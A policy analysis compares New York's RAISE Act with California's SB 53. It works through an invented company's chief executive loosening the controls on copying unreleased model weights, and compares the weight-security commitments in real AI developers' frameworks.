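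New York gives frontier developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. The 72 hours start when the company determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has, so it cannot delay the deadline by putting off a formal finding. But New York copied California's definition of an incident, which does not cover the theft of model weights unless someone has been hurt as a result.

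Large frontier developers must send the regulator the same quarterly summaries on internal use as in California. To use a different schedule, they need the regulator's agreement, while California requires only written notice. The New York office must also consider passing summaries and incident reports to the Attorney General, as appropriate.

Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Like SB 53, the act leaves open how to count violations, which matters more in New York because the maximum penalty rises after the first violation. If a court treated forty forbidden copies of a model's weights as forty violations, the maximum would be $118 million in New York and $40 million in California. If the court treated them as one violation, the maximum would be $1 million in either state.

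#### Registration, owners and fees

New York's section 1428 bars a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the regulator's costs. The regulator must publish a list of the companies that have filed, whereas California has no register of the companies its act covers.

A privately held company must name everyone who owns 5% or more of it, or who did at any time in the preceding five years. A publicly traded company must name only owners of 50% or more, and many companies have no such owner. The statement also gives three contacts for official inquiries. Companies must renew it every two years, or sooner if ownership of the model or the reported information changes materially. Ownership records can show who might be able to restrain a chief executive, but they don't show who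 can open the files.

The regulator can, after a hearing, impose a penalty of $1,000 a day on a company that fails to file or leaves false information uncorrected. That comes to $365,000 a year, which is very little for a company of this size. The Attorney General might seek much more on the ground that the company failed to transmit a required document.

The companies' fees cover all direct and indirect costs of administering the act, so the regulator can hire technical staff without competing for money in the state budget.

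#### Workers and private suits

The act has no whistleblower chapter, and neither did the bill that passed in June 2025, before the governor's amendments. In September 2026 Attorney General Letitia James urged AI workers to use her office's whistleblower portal (*New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices*, 2026). Anyone with inside knowledge can use it, anonymously if they wish, so a contractor or junior engineer doesn't have to work out whether they count as a "covered employee", as they would under SB 53.

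But a portal does not protect workers from being fired, so those who suffer retaliation have to rely on New York's general employment law, which section 1424 leaves in place. The act also does not require companies to run an anonymous internal channel or to brief directors on what employees report.

Section 1427 expressly creates no private right to sue for violations. A customer, shareholder or rival that sees a company ignoring its framework can complain to the Attorney General, but cannot sue under the act even if she declines to bring a case.

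### Could the regulator require notice before a change?

Section 1429 authorises the regulator to adopt rules "to implement the provisions of this article as needed". The regulator "may consider additional reporting or publication requirements", such as "the transmission of frontier AI frameworks to the office", if it determines that they would facilitate safety and transparency.

If the regulator adopted a rule requiring large frontier developers to notify it ten days before relaxing any control on access to unreleased weights, a developer would not need permission to make the change. But it could no longer legally remove a control and copy the weights on the same day.

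The wording supports this rule reasonably well. A notice to the regulator is a report, "additional" must mean something beyond what the act already requires, and the phrase "including but not limited to" shows that the examples are not exhaustive. The example about transmitting frameworks is particularly helpful. Companies already have to post their frameworks online, so sending the regulator the same text would achieve little beyond providing a dated official copy. The power is more useful if it covers text the public cannot see, such as an unredacted framework or a version that has not yet taken effect.

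The act's findings also help, because they call for "timely and accurate information" for the government, and a notice that arrives a month after the weights have left the developer's systems is hard to call timely. The findings also state that collective safety will depend in part on developers taking due care.

A company challenging the rule would start with the 30-day clause. The legislature considered what should happen when a framework changes and chose publication afterwards, so an agency that demands notice beforehand is arguably replacing the legislature's choice with its own. The regulator could answer that the 30 days apply to publication, while its rule concerns a separate notice to the state. This answer works well if the notice is due on the day of the change, but less well if it is due ten days earlier, because the company must then keep a control it wants to drop during those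 ten days. The rule could then seem to regulate the company's conduct, not just its reporting.

The bill's history can support either side. The June 2025 text required companies to send their protocols, and any materially modified version, to state agencies. Its replacement removed that duty, so a company could argue that the legislature had rejected it. But the replacement also lists sending frameworks among the requirements the regulator may consider, which suggests that the legislature left the decision to the regulator. Even the June text did not require advance notice, however, and a New York waiting period would be hard to reconcile with the governor's aim of matching California.

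A company's lawyers would certainly argue that "may consider", read strictly, lets the regulator consider new requirements but not impose them. That reading is weak, because an agency doesn't need a statute's permission to consider something.

Confidentiality is a more practical objection. The act exempts incident reports and internal-use assessments from the state's freedom-of-information law, but does not mention notices of planned changes. A notice explaining which control on the model weights was about to be removed would help someone trying to steal them. The regulator would have to require as little detail as possible or rely on the freedom-of-information law's general exceptions.

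A rule requiring notice on the day a change takes effect looks safe. Requiring short advance notice is arguable, and the regulator would have a stronger case defending it as a reporting rule with a narrow trigger than as a cooling-off period. A rule requiring the state's approval would almost certainly go too far, because nothing in section 1429 concerns permission.

Less ambitious rules could also help. The regulator could define "material", which the act leaves open, to cover any cut in the number of people who must approve access to weights. This would straightforwardly implement an existing duty. The regulator could also use the registration form, since under section 1428 the disclosure statement must contain "all the information required by the office" and companies must renew it after a material change. If companies had to state on the form who can authorise a transfer of weights, they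 would have to file again when the answer changed. But the filing would come after the change, and a court might limit the form to the corporate details listed later in the section.

A notice rule would be enforceable if a court accepted it as valid. The Attorney General can seek penalties when a large frontier developer fails to transmit a document required "under this article", and a notice required by a valid rule should qualify. The regulator could not veto the change, but it could ask the company's named contacts for an explanation or alert the Attorney General while the old rule was still in force. An executive who expected those questions might drop the plan, or might answer them and go ahead.

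### The regulator and the Attorney General's unit

Hochul proposed the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) early in 2026. According to the law firm Ogletree Deakins, DIGIT is meant to coordinate the state's work on online safety, social media, algorithmic pricing and chatbots as well as AI models. RAISE is therefore one of several responsibilities for the office, but it sits within the Department of Financial Services, which has long experience supervising the state's banks and insurers.

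DIGIT gained its first full-time employee on 21 September 2026, a little over three months before the act takes effect. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, identified him as deputy director Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer and former head of compliance at the AI security company Theta Lake. Gilman will oversee the act's rollout. From January 2028, DIGIT must publish annual reports, which can recommend amendments. Hochul said the state could also investigate safeguards such as an AI "kill switch", a means of shutting a model down.

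The registration portal opened on 10 November, and large frontier developers have until 1 January 2027 to register, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). DIGIT receives the registrations and incident reports and can penalise companies over their disclosure statements and fees. It cannot fine a company for breaking its framework or lying about it, so the Attorney General has to sue in those cases.

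James announced a unit for this work on 17 November, the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement and Transparency Unit (ASSET). StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026) reported that Cristy Phillips, formerly special counsel in the office's Economic Justice Division, will lead it. James wrote in *Here's What My Office Did This Week* (2026) that the unit is part of that division and will lend its expertise to the rest of her office. EconoTimes reported that hiring was still under way.

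ASSET will also help enforce laws on how chatbots respond to suicidal users, on chatbot features for children and on intimate images made with AI. Unlike those cases, a developer's quiet change to its rules on who may copy a file has no identifiable victim, so the unit may have little reason to investigate unless an employee reports it.

James's older powers may fill some of the gaps. Her September alert mentioned her authority over fraud, hacking and other illegal conduct, as well as the state's SHIELD Act. That act requires reasonable security for New Yorkers' private information, so it is a poor fit for model weights. Her general power to seek court orders against repeated or persistent illegality in business looks more useful. The RAISE Act itself now provides only for fines, but this power might let her stop a company that kept breaching its framework, unless the company had changed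 the framework first.

DIGIT can share what it learns with other governments without the reports losing their exemption from New York's freedom-of-information law. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposed using an existing platform for financial regulators to pass confidential reports between states. California's officials could then compare what a company had told New York about its internal use of a model with what the company had told them.

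## Worked example: a chief executive loosens the rules on access to model weights

Larkfield is an invented AI company based in California, with annual revenue of $20 billion. It has engineers in New York who work on its newest model, which it has not released. Its published framework requires two named security officers to approve any copy of unreleased weights. The chief executive wants a copy on a private server without asking the officers. The year is 2027, so both acts are in force.

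The chief executive could ignore the rule, amend it, get around it through an internal procedure, or amend it and redact the change. In each case, day 0 is the day she first acts.

### Ignoring the rule

- Day 0: On her order, an engineer copies the weights. Neither security officer approves.
- Day 1: A security analyst finds the transfer in the access logs.
- Day 4: The analyst reports it to California's Attorney General.
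- Day 20: A customer asks about security, and Larkfield replies that it follows its framework.
- Day 90: Larkfield's quarterly summary for California's Office of Emergency Services falls due. The company has not assessed the risk from the copy, so it has nothing to summarise.

Larkfield breaches the duty to comply on day 0 and probably the false-statement clause on day 20. It doesn't have to report the copying as a critical safety incident, because nobody has been hurt. If the analyst had kept quiet, the state might never have found out.

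Larkfield has to comply with its own written rule that two security officers approve every copy. Its lawyers would therefore fail if they argued that the weights clause in both acts concerns only "unauthorized" transfers and that the chief executive's order authorized them. That argument would be much stronger if the framework had promised only to prevent "unauthorized copying".

The lawyers might also blame a rogue individual. That defence has some force when a junior engineer evades a working control, but a chief executive's orders normally count as the company's. The RAISE Act, as the New York State Senate printed it, lets a large frontier developer argue that someone else was responsible for a harm, but the penalty here is for breaking the framework, and the Attorney General doesn't have to show any harm.

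The reply on day 20 is less clear-cut. The employee who wrote it may have believed it, and both acts excuse statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Neither act specifies whose knowledge counts when the writer is honest but the chief executive knows the statement is false. A court would have good reason to consider what she knew too, because otherwise executives could avoid liability by having uninformed staff make false statements for them.

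### Amending the framework first

- Day 0, morning: The chief executive signs an amended framework that lets one executive approve a copy.
- Day 0, afternoon: She approves her own request, and an engineer makes the copy.
- Days 1 to 29: Larkfield's website still shows the two-officer rule.
- Day 30: Larkfield publishes the new text, with a paragraph explaining that the old rule delayed urgent research.
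- Day 31: A journalist compares it with a saved copy of the old text.

If the amendment took effect on day 0, Larkfield has probably broken neither law. The public learns of the change a month after the copy was made, and restoring the rule would not recover the copy.

It is arguable whether the change took effect on day 0. The 30-day allowance suggests that it did, but SB 53 requires a company to write, implement, comply with and publish one framework, which suggests that the company must follow the version the public can read. In AGORA's copy of the act, section 5 also directs courts to construe the act liberally to achieve its purposes, and a binding rule that outsiders can't see does little for transparency. On that reading, copying the weights was a breach, and publishing the change on day 30 did not cure it. A cautious lawyer would tell the chief executive to publish the change before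 copying the weights.

Larkfield also has to be careful about what it tells people during the month. Leaving the old page up is probably lawful, because the acts allow time to replace it. But if a salesperson repeats the published rule on day 10, assuring a customer that two security officers approve every copy, the company has made a false statement.

Suppose the chief executive restores the two-officer rule on day 20. By day 30 the website is accurate again, and Larkfield might claim that it has no modified framework left to publish. The more natural reading is that the duty arises when a company makes a material modification. Larkfield would then have to publish both the loosened and the restored versions, with a justification for each, but an outsider would have no reason to ask for them.

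Cutting the number of approvers from two to one is surely a "material" change, however the word is defined, because requiring two approvers is most of the rule. Smaller changes are harder to judge. Larkfield could let an executive stand in for one officer, later drop the requirement that approvers work in security, and then accept a single approval in urgent cases. If the company judges each step immaterial, it publishes no justification and faces no 30-day deadline. A court could treat the steps as one change, but only if someone noticed them and brought a case.

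### Changing a procedure the framework never mentions

The framework doesn't explain how Larkfield chooses its two security officers. An internal manual gives that job to the head of security.

- Day 0: The chief executive rewrites the manual so that she names the officers.
- Day 1: She names two of her own aides.
- Day 2: Both aides approve the copy, and an engineer makes it.
- Day 30: Larkfield has nothing to publish.
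- Day 365: The yearly review leaves the sentence about copying unchanged.

Larkfield has followed its framework to the letter, and the public learns nothing.

The state could argue that the manual is part of the frontier AI framework, which both acts define as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for catastrophic risk. If it is, Larkfield has made a material modification without publishing it. A court might resist this reading, because every internal security manual would then have to be published, at least in redacted form. New York's requirement to describe practices "in detail" gives its Attorney General a better case, since a two-person rule does little to restrain someone who can pick both people. If Larkfield tells anyone that the rule stops its executives from taking weights, that statement is misleading.

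Real companies also keep some of their rules outside the document that the law enforces. OpenAI's designated framework under SB 53 is its *Frontier Governance Framework*. When it published that document, OpenAI (2026) said that its separate Preparedness Framework includes internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements. Anthropic likewise uses its Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary.

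The split has an innocent explanation. A company that risks a penalty for each promise in its legal framework will make fewer promises there, and it can promise more in a voluntary document. But if a safeguard appears only in the voluntary document, the company can drop it without breaching the duty to comply or triggering the 30-day clause. The company still can't lie about how it manages catastrophic risk.

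### Publishing the change with redactions

- Day 0: The chief executive amends the framework and copies the weights on the same day.
- Day 30: Larkfield publishes the new framework with a black bar over the words that identify who approves a copy. A note attributes the redaction to cybersecurity, and the justification mentions "organisational changes".
- Day 31: Readers can see that the rule has changed, but not that one person can now approve a copy.
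- Year five: Larkfield's duty to keep the unredacted text expires.

Both acts allow only redactions that are "necessary" for one of the listed purposes. Hiding the approvers' names is easy to defend, since a thief could use them to decide whom to bribe or impersonate. The number of approvers is much less useful to a thief, and Larkfield had been publishing it until the change. If the redaction wasn't necessary, the company failed to publish a compliant document, and either state's Attorney General could seek a penalty. To prove that, the Attorney General would have to see the redacted text, which would probably take a subpoena. The vague justification may be misleading if it disguises the real reason, but that would be hard to prove without internal messages.

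| What the chief executive does | What Larkfield breaches | What the public learns, and when | Who can sue over it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the rule | The duty to comply on day 0; probably the false-statement clause on day 20 | Nothing, unless someone leaks it or a state sues | Either Attorney General |
| Amends first, publishes by day 30 | Probably nothing | The new rule and the stated reason, by day 30 | Probably nobody |
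| Changes an unmentioned procedure | Probably nothing | Nothing | Probably nobody, though New York could argue that the framework lacked detail |
| Publishes with redactions | Possibly the duty to publish a compliant document | That the rule changed, by day 30 | Either Attorney General, if the redaction was unnecessary |

The last column leaves out lawsuits over retaliation. *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act*, by the law firm Steptoe, explains that SB 53 lets whistleblowers sue over retaliation or unlawful limits on reporting, but gives private parties no right to enforce its other provisions. The analyst could therefore sue if Larkfield fired her for her report, but she could not sue to have the copy deleted.

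### What she wants the weights for

The two-officer rule applies whatever the chief executive plans to do with the copy. Her purpose matters elsewhere in the two acts, because many of their provisions depend on the definition of catastrophic risk.

Suppose she wants the model's help in seizing political power. Under her close supervision, it finds compromising material on officials, writes propaganda and plans each step. The model doesn't help with a weapon of mass destruction, so that part of the definition doesn't apply. The part about crimes doesn't apply either, because it covers only conduct without meaningful human oversight. The remaining part covers a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". The state could argue that a model working secretly for one executive has evaded the company's control, and she would answer that she is the user and it is under her control.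 Even if the state won that point, a takeover that killed nobody and destroyed little property would fall below the casualty and damage thresholds.

Larkfield's framework therefore doesn't have to address this danger. SB 53 would protect a covered employee who suspected the plan and reported a breach of the two-officer rule. If the chief executive had amended the rule first, there would be no breach to report, and a report of the danger itself might not be protected.

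SB 53 also does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal government body. If a federal contract required Larkfield to hand over weights on the chief executive's signature alone, she might claim that the two-officer rule no longer applied to the transfer. The word "strictly" should make that claim difficult to defend, because the two officers could normally approve the transfer as well. New York's act has no matching exception.

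### An amendment procedure she has to follow

The strongest restraint in either act is one a company places on itself, because the duty to comply covers the framework's amendment procedure. If Larkfield's framework requires every amendment to be approved by the board and published before it takes effect, the chief executive can no longer change the rule alone and copy the weights the same day.

If the chief executive tries to loosen the rules without the board, Larkfield breaches its duty to comply with its framework. The state could add that the amendment never took effect, so the two-officer rule still applied and the copy was a second breach. Which version was binding would depend on the framework's terms. Publishing the amendment on day 30 would cure neither breach.

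It would also help whistleblowers, because an employee who knows that the board vote never happened can report a plain breach of the law.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* contains a procedure of this kind. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of implementing the policy, propose changes. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that the company briefs on its risk reports. Anthropic commits to publishing the new version on or before the day it takes effect and recording the differences in a change log.

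In Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, an Anthropic spokesperson rejected the suggestion that the policy "can be updated at any time" and pointed to the required board approval. But this procedure is in the voluntary policy, so SB 53 binds Anthropic to it only if the compliance framework also contains it.

A company could also write a much weaker clause. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, leadership can approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. This process covers only safeguards, but if Larkfield used it for amendments, its chief executive might be able to approve her own change and tell the board committee later.

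Even a strict clause requiring board approval must cover changes to itself. Otherwise the chief executive can delete the clause and then the two-officer rule. The clause also needs to define which changes go to the board, because an executive might otherwise call a deletion a clerical correction. It restrains her only as far as the directors are willing to refuse her. Neither act requires any of this, and a board that has adopted such a clause can vote to remove it.

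### What a breach costs, and whether a court could undo it

The maximum penalty is $1 million for a violation in California or a first violation in New York. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold. For Larkfield, with revenue of $20 billion, it is 0.005%, or about 26 minutes of revenue. Larkfield's revenue is realistic for a leading developer. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, put the company's annualised revenue above $20 billion for 2025.

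The total penalty depends on how courts count violations. If the unapproved copy and the false assurance to the customer are one violation each, the maximum is $2 million in California and $4 million in New York, where later violations can cost $3 million each. The combined $6 million is 0.03% of Larkfield's revenue. If the chief executive has a fresh copy made every day for 90 days and courts count each copy separately, the maximum rises to $90 million in California and $268 million in New York, or 1.8% of revenue in total. If courts treat the 90 days as one continuing violation, the maximum is $2 million across the two states. These figures are upper limits, and the company would pay the penalties rather than the chief executive.

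A court order to delete the copy would worry her more. SB 53 doesn't provide for one, but it leaves other state law in place. The obvious law to use is California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. California courts have long treated a breach of another statute as an "unlawful" practice, and the Attorney General can ask a judge to stop it. The order would matter much more than the civil penalty, which is at most $2,500 per violation.

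District attorneys can also sue under the Unfair Competition Law. Section 22757.15 of SB 53 reserves only the act's own civil penalty for the Attorney General. Larkfield would object that the act leaves enforcement to that office, an argument that looks weak given this wording, though a court might accept it. Private plaintiffs can sue only if they lost money or property because of the practice, which few people could show when the complaint is about a file stored on the wrong server.

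A judge could use such an order to make Larkfield delete the copy and go back to requiring two approvals. That would be useful if the chief executive had ignored the rule and investigators could still trace the copy. If she had lawfully amended the framework first, the state would have no unlawful practice to stop. It could try to argue that the change was "unfair", but that argument would be weak because the legislature expressly allowed companies to modify their frameworks. In New York, the Attorney General's general power covers repeated or persistent illegality, and making one copy may not count as either.

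### Does having to disclose the change restrain her?

Supporters of the acts don't expect disclosure to stop a company from changing its rules. Anthropic (2025), in endorsing SB 53, argued that the bill ensures companies' commitments "can't be abandoned quietly" as models become more capable or competition intensifies. It added that mandatory disclosure creates a level playing field, so a company that explains its safeguards is not at a disadvantage against a rival that doesn't. Larkfield's chief executive has to give a reason in writing, and the company is liable if the reason is a lie. Her engineers will read it, and some of them may know her real reason for the change.

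The case for letting companies change their rules quickly is also strong. If Larkfield discovered that a thief was impersonating one of the two officers, it would need a new approval system that night, and waiting for a state's permission would leave the weights exposed. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. In a Carnegie Endowment report, Ziosi and colleagues make the related argument that governments acting too early risk locking in policies that don't work. They say one purpose of SB 53 is to produce the evidence that later laws will need.

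*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, concedes that the act is a good first step but objects that a company can discard a commitment, even at the public's expense, "simply by publishing an updated policy". It adds that a company could lawfully publish a framework admitting that it does almost nothing about catastrophic risk. That is slightly overstated for New York, where the framework must describe in detail how the company handles each subject, but the RAISE Act doesn't set a minimum level of protection either. Inside Global Tech, a blog by the law firm Covington, notes that SB 53 doesn't expressly require companies to assess catastrophic risk or stop them from releasing a dangerous model.

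The group also complains that nobody systematically checks whether companies keep their commitments, and this applies most directly to an executive who simply ignores the rule. AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*, which is friendlier to the law, also says the state will have to rely on whistleblowers to learn of breaches. But late amendments narrowed who gets special protection, according to Winshell (2025) in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. At Larkfield, the state learned of the first copy only because one analyst read the logs and was willing to report her own chief executive.

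Stanford Law School's *California’s Disclosure Gambit* (2026) questions the theory behind such laws, that investors, customers and the public will punish bad conduct once they know about it. Its examples are financial disclosures that didn't prevent the 2008 crash, environmental impact statements that haven't stopped ecological damage, and food labels that haven't ended obesity. These are weak evidence, because a law can improve conduct without solving the whole problem, and research on comparable disclosure laws is a better guide. The essay's argument that information changes behaviour only if it comes with enforcement and performance standards is more persuasive. It also raises the concern that a single Attorney General's office, with hundreds of other priorities, has to bring every case.

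In response to Larkfield's announcement on day 30, engineers could resign or protest, directors could demand an explanation, and legislators could cite the change when they next amend the law. Customers probably have less influence, since few choose a supplier based on who is allowed to copy the weights of a model they can't use yet.

All of them would be reacting after the copy was made. If the chief executive wants a looser rule because it will speed up research for years, she has to live with those reactions, which may well change her mind in advance. But if she needs the weights only once, the announcement comes too late to stop her. Requiring the company to publish the change before it takes effect would at least give the board and staff a chance to object, but under both acts a company is bound by that requirement only if its own framework includes it.

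## What companies publish about protecting model weights

Larkfield's framework is clearer than those of real companies. OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI have each published a framework that covers how they protect model weights, but none of the passages on weights plainly requires two people to approve a copy. Anthropic has described a control of that kind, but in a report from May 2025, before SB 53 became law. The companies may be much stricter in practice, but the duty to comply covers only what a company has put in its framework, so an executive at one of them may have less to get around than Larkfield's did.

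### Which document is binding

Since December 2025, Anthropic has kept its binding Frontier Compliance Framework separate from its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. According to Anthropic, the compliance framework covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI systems and loss of control, along with weight protection and incident response. Anthropic expects the voluntary policy to go beyond the law in places and differ from it in others. Someone who reads only the voluntary policy, which is better known, may therefore be reading a promise that the state can't enforce.

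OpenAI followed in May 2026 with its Frontier Governance Framework, but that document is less clearly separate from its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI writes that the two documents "together describe" its practices, and it refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for details on who makes deployment decisions. California could argue that this reference makes the appendix part of the binding framework. The argument is weaker for the rest of the Preparedness Framework, because OpenAI explicitly identifies the Frontier Governance Framework as its framework under SB 53.

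The same document is also the public summary of a separate Safety and Security Framework that OpenAI keeps under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. This is slightly awkward in California, because if that framework contains the actual protocols for catastrophic risk, Californians have received only a summary of them.

Google, Meta and xAI each appear to rely on one document. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 2026) does not state that it is Google's framework under SB 53. In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a reviewer at the research organisation GovAI found no sign of a separate compliance document. The reviewer tentatively welcomed this, having thought it unnecessary for Anthropic and OpenAI to keep separate documents. Unless Google has another framework, version 3.1 is the one the Attorney General would enforce.

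Meta replaced its earlier framework the same month, announcing the change in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). Two passages in the new document, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, follow SB 53 closely. Meta will send "relevant authorities" summaries of its assessments of internal use, as appropriate. It is also developing a channel for employees to report, in the statute's words, a "specific and substantial danger" from catastrophic risk.

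In December 2025, xAI stated that its framework complied with SB 53 (xAI, 2025). The version in force since 30 June (xAI, 2026) doesn't mention SB 53 and takes some of its terms from the European code instead, but the act applies to it regardless.

Keeping a single document also has a drawback for the public. Every promise in it is enforceable, so the company's lawyers have a reason to soften each one.

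### RAND's five security levels

RAND's 2024 report on securing model weights offers a yardstick for these documents. It grades a developer's security by the most capable attacker the developer could probably stop:

- SL1: amateurs;
- SL2: professional hackers making opportunistic attempts;
- SL3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders;
- SL4: routine operations by the leading state hacking agencies;
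- SL5: the highest-priority operations of the most capable states.

Protection against insiders starts at SL3, so a company that aims only for SL2 does not claim it can stop its own staff from stealing model weights. The scale has no separate level for an executive who can turn off the security controls.

Google explicitly ties its framework to these levels. For a model that could seriously help with a cyberattack, with large-scale manipulation, or with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, it recommends "Security Level 2+". This is SL2 with extra measures against insiders and against well-resourced attackers who don't work for a state. Google recommended plain SL2 until it amended the framework in April. State hackers might want a model that helps with cyberattacks, but Google recommends no higher level for such models because it thinks defenders could adapt after a theft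 and the harm to innovation from stronger security would probably outweigh the benefit.

Google recommends level 3 for a model that has substantially accelerated AI development. It recommends level 4 for a model that could fully automate the work of any Google team trying to improve AI capabilities, but stresses that the whole industry would have to adopt that level.

These commitments are weaker than they look from the numbered levels alone. Google DeepMind presents each level as a recommendation for the field. It can accept a model below the recommended level if it judges the model's security adequate, for example because that security matches what other companies apply to similar models. If its rivals loosened their protections, Google could therefore loosen its own and still follow its framework. In a footnote, Google says it means RAND's goals for each level, not the concrete measures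 RAND listed. That is reasonable, since RAND itself warned against treating the list as a compliance regime, but without the measures an outsider has little to check.

The security levels also depend on what a model can do. Google schedules its full capability test before a model's first release outside the company, so the weights could exist for some time before anyone decides which level they need, though Google says it applies security measures earlier "where appropriate".

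Anthropic has its own scale of AI Safety Levels (ASL), which is easy to confuse with RAND's. Its ASL-3 measures of May 2025, which it said included "two-party authorization systems", aimed to protect weights from non-state attackers. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, an online critique, quotes the voluntary policy's list of the attackers it covered at the time, which ranged from hacktivists and terrorists to corporate espionage teams and Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic promised controls against "basic insider risk" but put "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders" out of scope. It has since rewritten that policy.

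The current OpenAI and xAI frameworks don't mention a RAND level, and Meta's table of risk thresholds doesn't set one. OpenAI instead refers to general security standards such as ISO 27001, and xAI to ones such as NIST 800-171, a US government standard. These standards cover how an organisation runs its security, but don't indicate which attackers it could keep away from a model's weights.

### The passages on weights, compared

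The entries for Anthropic come from the 2025 report and the voluntary policy. SB 53 binds the company to them only if its compliance framework repeats them.

| Company | Access and approval | Attackers and insiders | Who handles changes to the document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (voluntary, 2025) | "two-party authorization systems" | Included "internal employees", but not "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders" | The board approves changes to the voluntary policy |
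| OpenAI | "access controls (e.g., multi-factor authentication, multi-party approval, and detailed logging)" | Names no outside attackers; monitors staff for "anomalous activity" | Legal staff run the process; a board committee sees material updates "for oversight" |
| Google DeepMind | "identity and access management practices"; from level 3, possibly measures "to prevent unilateral access" | "insider threats and well-resourced non-state external actors" | "the appropriate corporate governance bodies" review them |
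| Meta | "heightened access controls to model weights" for high-risk models | "internal and external threat actors" | The Director of Alignment and Risk, under the Chief AI Officer |
| xAI | "role-based access controls" | "sophisticated non-state actors, insider threats, state-sponsored actors and other foreseeable actors" | Names nobody |

Suppose the chief executive of one of these companies ordered a copy of unreleased weights without a second approval, as Larkfield's did.

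OpenAI's framework gives multi-party approval as an example of its access controls, introduced by "e.g." in what it calls a "non-exhaustive list" of measures. Most readers would take this to mean that OpenAI does use multi-party approval, so the sentence might become misleading if the company abandoned the practice altogether. But OpenAI hasn't promised multi-party approval for every copy, so it is harder to call a single unapproved copy a breach. If OpenAI cut the number of approvers from three to two, or required approval for some models only, the sentence would still be accurate and the company wouldn't have to publish an amendment.

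Google would have a similar answer. It mentions measures against "unilateral access", which Larkfield's rule prevents, only in a footnote saying that level 3 "may include" them. The extra measures it lists at level 2+, such as dedicated insider-risk teams and background checks, are also only examples. Google also judges that its baseline controls, such as background checks and access restrictions, are enough for now against insiders who might misuse a dangerous model, though a background check does little to guard against misuse by a chief executive.

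Oddly, Meta commits to heightened access controls without qualification for a "high" risk model, but for a more dangerous "critical" one it commits to them only as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable". Meta partly explains this by observing that strict limits on access to weights are "functionally incompatible with continued active development", because developers need to work with the model. It says it will continue developing a "critical" model only if its safeguards bring the risk down. Still, a company accused of failing to restrict access to its most dangerous weights could reply that doing so would have been commercially impracticable.

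Meta also promises a "baseline of controls" against internal and external attackers, but only for models "we release under this Framework". It calls strong security "important" for models still in development but does not commit to any. SB 53's requirement specifically concerns unreleased weights. Meta could answer that most models it releases were once unreleased and had the same controls then, though the text does not say so explicitly.

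At xAI, access depends on a person's role. The framework doesn't identify who defines the roles, and a chief executive could presumably redefine one.

None of these passages treats executives differently from other staff. In OpenAI's framework, they fall under "employees and contractors", whom the company screens and trains. The people who would monitor executives ultimately work for them. This problem is especially clear at Meta, where the Chief AI Officer, the Director of Alignment and Risk, or both oversee access to the weights of critical-risk models. The director is also responsible for updating the framework, under the officer's supervision. Employees' reports of breaches of the framework go to both of them and to an internal governance team, so the Chief AI Officer would receive a report accusing that same officer of loosening the access rules. SB 53 lets a company withhold a report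 from an officer accused in it, but Meta's description of its reporting channel does not include this exception.

#### Changes and redactions

Board approval before an amendment takes effect was the best restraint on Larkfield's chief executive, but OpenAI, Google and xAI don't promise it. OpenAI's executives may propose changes, its legal staff decide which are necessary, and the board's Safety and Security Committee receives the material ones. OpenAI sets no date for telling the committee and gives it no stated power to refuse. It promises to publish the changes, with reasons, within 30 days, the longest SB 53 allows. At Google, unnamed governance bodies review updates. The GovAI reviewer called Google's new governance section "thin" and complained that it omits who can block a deployment and what happens when teams disagree.

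The security passages from OpenAI, Google and xAI contain no marked redactions, and are short and general enough not to need any. Leaving a detail out is also easier than redacting it, because SB 53 requires developers to explain redactions and keep the full text, but these duties don't apply to details that were never in the framework. For example, xAI says in its public framework that it will maintain a "Security Goal", an internal statement of the attackers its measures should stop, but doesn't reproduce the document there.

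### Which promises someone could prove broken

A few of the promises are specific enough that a witness or a document could show a breach:

- OpenAI encrypts weights both in storage and in transit, screens employees and contractors, and publishes material updates within 30 days.
- xAI encrypts weights, keeps a written Security Goal and reviews it at least once a year.
- Google reviews its framework, and its own adherence to it, at least once a year.
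- Meta includes an overview of its weight security in the report it publishes with each new frontier model it releases.

Most of the remaining text describes an approach. OpenAI says it "tightly" manages access and applies "appropriate" mitigations, and Google says it implements "state-of-the-art" security. Showing that a company had fallen short of terms like these would require testimony from opposing experts, and the company would have written most of the records they relied on.

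The promises that can be verified would do little to stop Larkfield's chief executive from copying the weights. Encryption stops a thief who lacks the key, but she can order someone to use the key. Screening happens before a person gets access, so it doesn't limit what they do afterward. The yearly reviews and the 30-day deadline apply to the published document, and a company could meet both requirements while letting one person copy anything.

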